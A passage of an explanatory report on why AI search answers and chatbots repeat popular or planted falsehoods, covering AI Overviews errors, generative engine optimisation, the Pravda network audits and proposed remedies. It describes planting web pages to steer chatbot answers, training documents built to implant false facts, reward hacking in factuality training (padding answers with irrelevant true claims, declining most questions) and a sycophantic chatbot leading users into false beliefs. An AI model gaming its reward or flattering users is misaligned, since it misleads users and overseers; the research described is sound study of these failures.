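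Google announced more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and of user posts that might mislead, and it tried to stop AI Overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions. It also reported that fewer than one in seven million queries with an AI Overview had produced content that violated its policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content and does not measure how often the answers were false. On accuracy, Google wrote only that AI Overviews had done about as well in its tests as featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a web page.

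Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the mistake about putting glue on pizza. 9to5Google reported that a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an AI Overview that answered the question. Both 9to5Google and Android Authority reported that its sources this time were news articles about the original mistake. Google then appears to have switched off AI Overviews for such queries.

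Limiting forum posts could not have prevented the second error, because the advice now also appeared on reputable sites, where journalists had repeated it to report that it was wrong. Their wording closely matched the question. To answer correctly, the model had to detect that the journalists were describing the advice as a mistake and that the question had an absurd premise.

### A winner before the fight

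On 19 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues collected trending Google searches. One was "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", about a boxing match scheduled for that night. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner, but its only source for this was a satirical Facebook post. Joshua won by knockout in the sixth round, according to Netflix Tudum's *Anthony Joshua Defeats Jake Paul by Sixth-Round Knockout* (2025).

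No page could truthfully have named a winner yet, so this was a data void that would fill within hours. The question was worded as if the fight were over, so a system looking for a page that answered it would rank the joke as more relevant than an accurate preview.

Google seems to be cautious about newly trending searches. AI Overviews appeared for only 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. Grossman and colleagues suggest that this may be a deliberate safeguard, and Google wrote in 2024 that it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news.

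Popularity is a poor explanation for this error, because the false result was not widely published. Giving more weight to heavily visited sites might even have helped, since the big sports sites were presumably still running previews with the date of the fight. Counting claims would not have helped if the system counted only pages that named a winner, because the only such page named Paul. The system needed to recognise the post as satire, or to check the date and answer that nobody had won yet.

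## Publishers who write for chatbots, and chatbots that feed on their own text

Many publishers now write for AI systems as well as for people. Once they know which features get a page into an AI answer, they can add them, and those features then become weaker evidence about the page.

Suppose 100 reliable pages and 100 unreliable ones discuss magnets and arthritis. Half of the reliable pages and a tenth of the unreliable ones have a title that matches the question people ask. A page with a matching title is then reliable 83% of the time (50 out of 60). If all the unreliable publishers switch to matching titles and the reliable ones change nothing, this falls to 33% (50 out of 150), and a page with a matching title is more likely to be unreliable. If the reliable publishers then all switch too, it rises to 50%, and the title no longer helps a search engine identify reliable pages. This is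 the adversarial Goodhart effect described earlier. The damage depends on who responds first, and a shop usually has more to gain from a reader than a hospital does.

Responding to a measure can also be useful. If the hospital retitles its page in words patients use, more of them will find it.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing or altering web pages so that AI systems cite them or recommend what they describe. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term. They worried that AI answers would cost small businesses their visitors, and they wanted to give website owners some control. Their simplest measure of success is

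visibility = words in the sentences that cite a page / words in the whole answer

If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. Another version gives more weight to sentences near the top.

The researchers used questions from a set of 10,000. For each one, they fetched Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, such as simplifying the language or making the tone more authoritative. Adding quotations, statistics and references worked especially well, increasing a page's share of the answer by around 40%, for example from 20% to about 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial system, the gains reached 37%.

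These shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so one page's gain comes mostly from other pages' shares. The experiment changed one page at a time, but if five publishers all added statistics, they could not all gain 40%. Visibility also doesn't measure accuracy, so an invented statistic counts as much as a real one if the model uses it.

When a language model rewrites a page to add statistics, it often invents them. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 fictional brands on a real website. Each brand had six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. One product kept its original description and reviews, and a different GEO method rewrote those of each of the other five. An automated checker flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, because they contained numbers that the specifications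 contradicted or did not support. It flagged only 6 of the 320 descriptions from the other methods. The checker agreed with human reviewers on all 50 descriptions that they also reviewed.

Kong and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to rank the products. The version written by a method called CORE came first for 76%, 68% and 66% of the brands respectively, far more often than any other version and well above the 17% expected by chance. CORE tests its text on a ranking model and revises it based on where the product ranks, rather than applying fixed advice. In its last phase, it also used rankings from ChatGPT itself. Since the products were identical, CORE's whole advantage came from the wording. But CORE also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest shop could not do.

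Text tuned to some models can fail with another. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often ranked the original first. Any two of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini chose the same top product for only 49–66% of the brands. CORE's success rate on ChatGPT also depended on the order of the links, at 74% in one order and 94% in the reverse.

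In the brand experiment described earlier, rewriting a page without changing its facts barely affected its rank. Those rewrites had no feedback from a ranker, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Getting found

Kong and colleagues gave the systems the addresses of the pages, so they tested how the models ranked products but not whether a search would have found the pages. Most GEO research likewise keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

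On live systems, a persuasive rewrite can help a page only if the chatbot's search finds it. In the 90-day study by Chen and Koudas, retrieval explained far more of the variation in ChatGPT's citations than page properties did. When they replayed the questions, ChatGPT's searches returned 26 pages on average, and its answers cited three. ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages at the top of its search results but only 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

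The study also tested common advice from GEO consultants, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQs). Across all websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18% more citations than pages without one. Among pages on the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Websites that get many citations for other reasons are also more likely to use FAQ blocks, which appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels showed the same pattern. A consultant who compared different websites could therefore sincerely believe that the advice works.

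How well a page matched the questions did hold up as a predictor of citations. Among pages on the same website, a title that matched one standard deviation better went with 14% more citations. This is only an association, but a plausible one, because the systems search for pages that match their queries in meaning. It is also hard to object to, since a good page answers the question people ask.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

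Gao and colleagues designed CHASE, the simulation mentioned earlier, to see what happens when many publishers keep trying to rank higher. They started with documents for 120 queries, 20 in each of six subject areas. In each round, a language model ranked the documents for each query five times in shuffled order. Software compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, including length, headings and the density of statistics, and identified the five that best separated the two groups.

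Each document outside the top tenth then had about a 29% chance of being rewritten by a second model, which moved those five features towards the winners' average. The model could be told to add phrases such as "according to", but it was told not to invent facts. A third model graded the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and its grades agreed moderately well with people's.

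The correlation in the table is between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality grade.

| Subject area | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds | Correlation at the start | Correlation after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Video games | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Books | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Web questions | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
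| News | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Debate | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Resembling the winners was a poor sign of quality even at the start. Quality itself fell noticeably only for books and rose for retail.

Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain why the correlations fell. When Gao and colleagues chose the target features at random, the correlation fell much less in news and did not fall in retail or debate. But the results are noisy. In news, the correlation was 0.19 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and 0.06 five rounds later.

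A check of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them, despite the instructions. A document that never reached the top tenth could expect about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried the same independent risk, the document would have nearly a one in five chance of picking up at least one invention. The next rewrite would then start from a text containing the invention, under instructions to preserve every factual claim.

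CHASE could overstate or understate the problem in practice. Its ranker never changed, whereas search companies adjust theirs when they notice manipulation. But its simulated publishers were all instructed to be honest, and real ones may not be.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Germain's account, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in his blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

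Despite that title, the claim did not need to enter any model's training text. Futurism explains that the trick works when an AI tool searches the web for something its training text doesn't cover. Hardly anyone had searched for this subject before, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's graph of searches for it as a flat line.

The page had filled a data void, as the joke about eating rocks did. Every newly invented claim starts out in such a void, because nobody could have denied it before it was made.

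Some of the chatbots noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a statement that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, published a rival claim to the title, but the AI answer still named Germain. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that this was because several pages were by then repeating his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. This is only a guess, but the situation he describes resembles the second glue-on-pizza error.

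Germain also said that companies do the same thing for profit, and that he had traced AI answers about a medical product to a fake study on the web. He mentioned research, without naming it, in which about 44% of cases had ChatGPT citing a list of the best products from a company that ranked its own product first.

A single page probably influences a chatbot's answer more when the model has little information about the product already. Chen and Koudas compared home internet, where the models had information about the big brands, with a small market for business software, where ChatGPT's model had very little about the vendors. In the software market, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited an outside page that mentioned the vendor. For home internet, they were about four times as high. Both figures are associations, so they don't prove that the cited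 pages caused ChatGPT to name the vendors.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 on some 150 web domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The articles mostly repeat Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network's real audience is AI systems. They reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

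Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this and got a far lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers supporting a false claim | 34% | 5% |

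The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked questions in three styles, which it called "Innocent", "Leading" and "Malign", according to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. One question was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", about Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked for a yes or no answer to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard's question assumes that the ban happened, and chatbots often accept a false assumption, as they did with teachers' requests based on myths about the brain.

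The two figures would be consistent if chatbots gave false answers to 5% of NewsGuard's neutral questions and about 48% of the others, which averages to a third. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit, also found a rate of a third, for a different Russian network. The rates may be similar because how the questions are asked matters more than the number of articles, but two audits are too few to show this.

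Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules, and for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as false. The second criticism is hard to judge because NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, at 48% of answers, but nobody can check the borderline cases without the scoring rules. The timing may matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave the companies time to react.

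NewsGuard tested only falsehoods that the Pravda network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of these and wrote eight questions of their own, three about well-known claims and five about details found only in Pravda articles. This mix let them test when chatbots cite the network. Neither group took its questions from what people ordinarily ask.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
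|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The Pravda network's millions of articles had no visible effect on answers to questions that reputable news outlets had covered well. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, rather than successful "grooming" of the models. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, although about a third of the other 30 described reports as conflicting.

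Most of the false answers had no visible link to Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network, while Microsoft's Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to it. Gemini's errors may have come from its training text, other websites or invention, and the audit cannot show which. The audit used only 13 questions, so changing a few of them could have changed the rates a lot.

The distinction between manipulation and data voids seems too sharp. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a deliberate campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda sites translate almost everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, and a person who asks about one of those topics gets the same answer whether or not the network targeted it.

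Neither audit tested whether Pravda articles had entered the models' training text. Wikipedia is one possible route, since many developers train on it and DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence campaigns, found Wikipedia pages that cite the network.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Language models have made it easy to fill a website with text, and AI search now cites some of that text. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems. They collected the text of 19,154 pages that the systems cited and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written.

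| System | Share of cited pages classed as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This assumes that all 105 articles really were AI-written, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm.

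Only 2.9% of these pages came from the 25 websites that the systems cited most often. One of the larger sources was a site that calls itself an AI-powered research tool and admits that "Accuracy is hard." A chatbot that cites this site is supporting its answer with another AI system's answer.

An AI-written page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a researcher may have used a chatbot to polish the English. The audit did not check accuracy. It also did not measure how common AI-written pages are on the web as a whole, so it cannot show whether they are over- or under-represented in AI search results.

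### Training on the results

AI-written pages can also end up in the training text for the next model. Suppose that 70% of the human-written pages on some question give the false answer. A model trained on them and run at a temperature of 0.5 gives that answer about 84% of the time, as calculated earlier. If the model's answers make up 16% of the next training collection, the false share of the collection rises to 72%. Repeating the process with the same proportions raises the false share to about 73%, where the human-written pages keep it from rising further. If half of each new collection is AI-written, the false share levels off at about 83%. If nobody adds human-written pages, it climbs towards 100%.

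By the same arithmetic, the share of false pages shrinks when most human-written pages are right. If 30% of human-written pages give the false answer and 16% of each new collection is AI-written, the false share falls to about 27%. The loop makes the majority answer more common, so on this simple model it would reduce the share of false pages about vaccines but increase it for magnets.

Experiments show a cruder kind of damage when models train only on their own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a small language model on text from its previous generation. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about English church towers to continue, it produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare material disappears first in this process, which the researchers call *model collapse*. Later theoretical work found that adding human-written text can prevent collapse under some conditions.

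*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) applies the idea to people. In its simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to learn something the traditional way, more cheaply through AI, or not at all. A bell curve represents everything there is to know, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional learning samples randomly from the whole curve, while AI samples only within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge.

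Peterson measures how far public knowledge, p, is from the truth, q, with the *Hellinger distance*:

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

The distance is 0 when the two curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations it was 0.09 if AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 if AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price. Peterson summarises the 20% result as public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than when AI was no cheaper.

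These figures depend on the model's assumption that each new generation mistakes existing public knowledge for the full range of ideas, so that AI then takes the middle of an already narrowed curve. Without new generations, the tails shrink but the problem doesn't keep getting worse. The damage is also limited if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and go looking for it. If AI covers everything within two standard deviations, there is hardly any effect. The figure of 0.75 is a modelling choice, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a real chatbot.

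In this simulation, AI does harm by supplying too narrow a range of information, though none of it is false. On subjects where the correct view is rare, that narrowness would lead to error.

Researchers have measured some parts of the loop. Controlled tests show that wording can change a page's rank once a model has retrieved it, and one audit has counted AI-written pages among the sources. The evidence on what gets a page retrieved is correlational, and the evidence on new falsehoods reaching answers comes from a few cases and small sets of questions. The effects of many publishers competing for rank, and of whole societies relying on AI, have been studied only in simulations. The closest recorded case to a complete loop is the glue-on-pizza advice, but people wrote the articles that connected one AI answer to the next.

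## Attempts to reward truth instead of popularity

Developers can change what a system selects for at every step between the training text and the published answer. Each remedy introduces a new proxy for truth, which may be much better than popularity but can still favor false claims.

### Labelling and weighting training text

Pretraining data usually mixes medical reviews with pages from bracelet shops, without labeling the source of either. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without them.

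In models with 1.6 billion weights, the labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5% and the average over ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. Models trained without labels on 50% more text scored about as well, at 37.8% and 56.7%. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the gain on TruthfulQA may be due to chance.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string of characters, the average score over the ten tests stayed the same, so the gain need not come from recognizing reputable names. The model may still have learned which groups of documents were reliable, or it may only have learned to sort text by kind.

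Labels also let people steer the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when they were preceded by the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site also helped. The new proxy for truth is therefore the kind of text that usually appears at such an address, and anyone can register an address that sounds respectable.

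Other studies suggest that the benefit comes partly from information about topic. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the full address helped more than the domain alone, and the rest of the address often indicates a page's subject. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text when they had little context, as they would with a one-line question about magnets.

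Signs of credibility inside a document seem to matter even less. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents written to implant false facts. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, or removing every sign of credibility, had little effect on how firmly the models adopted them, while consistency between the documents mattered more.

A developer could use this tendency by repeating reliable sources more often during training, much as Olmo 3's recipe repeats high-scoring pages. That requires an accurate way to score reliability, but the rebuilt GPT-3 filter barely separated reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

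### Weighting sources in a search

Search software can also apply weights when it ranks pages. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple rule:

score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source

The hand-set weights are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.5 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.3 for AI-written text. Each source's similarity is multiplied by its weight, so a shop classed as an unknown source with a similarity of 0.9 scores about 0.32, while a peer-reviewed medical review with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57 and ranks first.

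The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%. The misleading documents all had low weights, but they still made up 14 of the 50 top results, down from 16, and became more common for two of the questions. The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. It also assumes that labels are honest, so an advertisement that its publisher labeled as peer-reviewed would get the highest weight.

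Software could instead estimate credibility from the pages themselves. *CrEst* (2025) scores a document by how closely it resembles the other retrieved documents, so its supposed measure of credibility is again repetition. According to the paper, this method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, as is the case with magnets.

Even a correct reliability score helps only if the model uses it sensibly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did not revise their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Their revisions had a correlation of 0.07 with a source's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, so neither mattered much. When researchers asked the models to rate the sources first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with independent ratings, so the models had some ability to tell which sources to trust but hardly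 used it.

Some models have the opposite weakness and follow a stated score too readily. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and told models how often that source was right. When the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which models followed the source rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model, from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model, and from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is reasonable, but the models had no evidence for that figure other than the prompt.

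### Rewarding supported claims

A *factuality reward* is meant to score accuracy during tuning. Software splits an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information, then looks for evidence on each. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. If an answer contains T claims and the model judges S of them supported, the answer's precision is S/T.

Precision alone would favour an answer that makes one safe claim and stops. Many methods therefore also measure recall, the smaller of 1 and S/K, where K is the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. They combine the two:

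F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer about magnets with ten claims, six of them supported, has a precision of 0.6. If K is 20, its recall is 0.3 and its F1@K is 0.4.

The new proxy for truth is whether the evidence the software finds supports a claim. If a web search on whether magnets relieve arthritis returns mostly pages from shops that sell them, the claim that they do may count as supported, and the reward will favour a popular error.

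In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five published methods, first in settings as close to the originals as they could.

| Method | What training rewards | Result of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A high share of supported claims | Factuality improved, but helpfulness suffered more than published |
| FactAlign | Supported claims, scored by answer and by sentence | The released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a retrained one fell by 2.6 |
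| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and declining rather than being wrong | The published score rose as claimed, because the released model declined 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | A high share of supported claims, plus a small bonus for relevance | Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 as published |
| FAITH | Answers suited to whether the model is likely to know the fact | Precision rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the same stages as published |

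The published gains came from different models, training data and tests, so nobody could compare them. Amatya and colleagues trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each of the five methods and ran the same tests on every resulting version. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. For the biographies, software checked each claim against ten web search results, and the last column counts only supported claims that were relevant to the request.

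| Model | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: declined | SimpleQA: correct | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 41.6% | 10.8% | 3.4% | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.8% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 36.8% | 5.2% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
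| FAITH | 17.0% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

None of the methods significantly beat the base model overall. FAITH's high precision on biographies is an artefact of its answers shrinking to a few words, with 0.6 claims on average. FactGRPO had one small but significant gain, of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after the relevance filter, but it was no longer significant with a slightly larger K.

The large drops on TruthfulQA, about 25 points for FAITH and 18 for FactGRPO, mostly came before the factuality rewards were applied. Both methods begin by training the model to imitate example answers. After that stage alone, the scores were already 16.5% and 23.6%, and the rewards that followed hardly changed them. FAITH's examples were short quiz answers, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

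### True statements about the wrong subject

FactGRPO's reward shows how a factuality score can rise without a useful answer. In the version that Amatya and colleagues used for the common tests, a properly formatted answer earned

S/(1 + T) + up to 0.1 for relevance

A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so it earns nothing from the first term. An answer with 14 claims, all supported, earns 14/15, or 0.93, whatever the claims are about. A relevant answer with 10 supported claims out of 15 earns at most 10/16 + 0.1, or about 0.73.

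In an earlier training run without the relevance bonus, the first term rewarded answers that did not address the request. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model from that run wrote that it had no information about him, then that garden designers consider climate and soil. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced a history of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. Adding the bonus in the second run brought no measurable benefit.

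About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and answers with more of these claims received higher rewards on average. The reward clearly favors such padding, but it is less clear that training made it more common, because the untrained base model already padded its answers. When only relevant claims were counted, precision on biographies fell by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 for the base model. On a second set of factual requests, it fell by 15.3 points for FactGRPO and 12.7 for the base model.

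The reproductions have other limits. For the common tests, the researchers used one fairly small model, trained it once per method and adjusted only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO received about a tenth of the training reported in its paper, and the researchers had to replace FLAME's reward models because nobody had released the originals. Any of these methods might do better with longer training.

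The scoring is also somewhat unreliable. When the researchers regraded TruthfulQA with a different model, up to a third of the labels changed, although the two large drops remained. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The study is good evidence that these methods don't transfer easily to another model, but much weaker evidence that factuality rewards cannot work.

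### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed combining many people's answers by choosing the one that gets more votes than those people predict, rather than the most common one.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outvoted. About a third of a group of MIT students gave the right answer, according to RetailWire, but the group predicted on average that only 23% would, which made "no" surprisingly popular.

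To see why this works, imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people say yes. If it isn't, 60% still do, so the majority says yes in both worlds. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they begin by treating the two as equally likely and use their own hunch as evidence:

- Someone inclined to say yes gives the first world a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. She predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78% yes votes.
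- Someone inclined to say no gives the first world a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2, and predicts 66% yes votes.

In the real world, 60% of people are in the first group, so the average prediction is about 73%. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, so the method picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be about 77% and 90% would vote yes, so the method would pick "yes".

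Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The method uses surprise as a proxy for truth, which works only if some people have the relevant evidence and the rest predict votes sensibly. The question about magnets might suit the method well, since rheumatologists know both the evidence and what most people believe. If the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can still be wrong.

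### Polling language models

Asking one model the same question many times is easy, but if its most likely answer is wrong, the most common answer in a large enough sample will almost certainly be wrong too. This is Condorcet's result for voters who are usually wrong, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a version for questions with any number of possible answers.

Combining answers from several models would help if the models made different mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models. They compared five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular method, on common-sense, factual, expert and forecasting questions. No method consistently did better than taking a single answer.

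On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other tests, the opposite did no better than chance. The surprisingly popular method needs an informed minority that expects to be outvoted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of models rarely contain one. Their models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth. Some pairs tended to pick the same letter when asked to choose A, B, C or D after a meaningless string of characters.

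Language models may make the same errors partly because they share a bias towards familiar names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity with Wikipedia data. The bias towards popular but wrong options was strongest on questions designed as popularity traps.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a different reason for the surprisingly popular method's failure. They argue that it corrects a bias that is common in human crowds but weaker in capable models. In a simulation of four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting got 85.1% of two-option questions right and the surprisingly popular method got 79.9%.

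They also devised an inverse version, which calculates the predicted votes as if each model had given a different answer. It reached 90.5% in the simulation. With four real models on the MMLU exam questions, its advantage over majority voting shrank to 0.7 points (90.0% against 89.3%). On questions where at least two of the four chose the same wrong option, majority voting got 17.2% right and the inverse version 18.7%. Their best method, which weights each model's votes by its estimated accuracy, got only 24.8% right.

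The surprisingly popular method may still be useful for measuring uncertainty. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items. The method and related ones were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but their confidence scores matched their accuracy better, with 21–32% less calibration error.

Agreement between models is much more useful for reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across several models to choose among 12 candidate solutions that one model had generated for each problem. On every benchmark with room for improvement, this did better than any other method that had no access to the answers. Its success depended on the models making different errors. Models can get a calculation wrong in many ways, but a popular myth leads them all to the same wrong answer.

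Agreement can also serve as a training reward. In *peer prediction*, a model earns more for answers that help predict what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that this makes honest reporting the best strategy if all participants start with the same beliefs about the world, an assumption it calls unrealistic. Even then, an honest answer can be false, for example when a model believes that magnetic bracelets work.

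### Flattery that uses only facts

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that never said anything false, as if a factuality check worked perfectly, to see whether it could still mislead people.

Their simulated user starts with a 50% belief in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot mentions one at random, while a flattering chatbot that must be truthful mentions one that supports her opinion, if either does.

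When she voices the false opinion, the impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. The flattering chatbot can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports the opinion, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She assumes the facts are a fair sample, so each one that supports the false opinion multiplies its odds by 1.5. Twelve more facts for it than against it are enough to make her 99% sure it is true. As she grows more confident, she voices the false opinion more often and hears still more facts that support it.

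The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, this happened in half of the conversations. Restricting it to true statements lowered the rate, but even a truthful chatbot that flattered in 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

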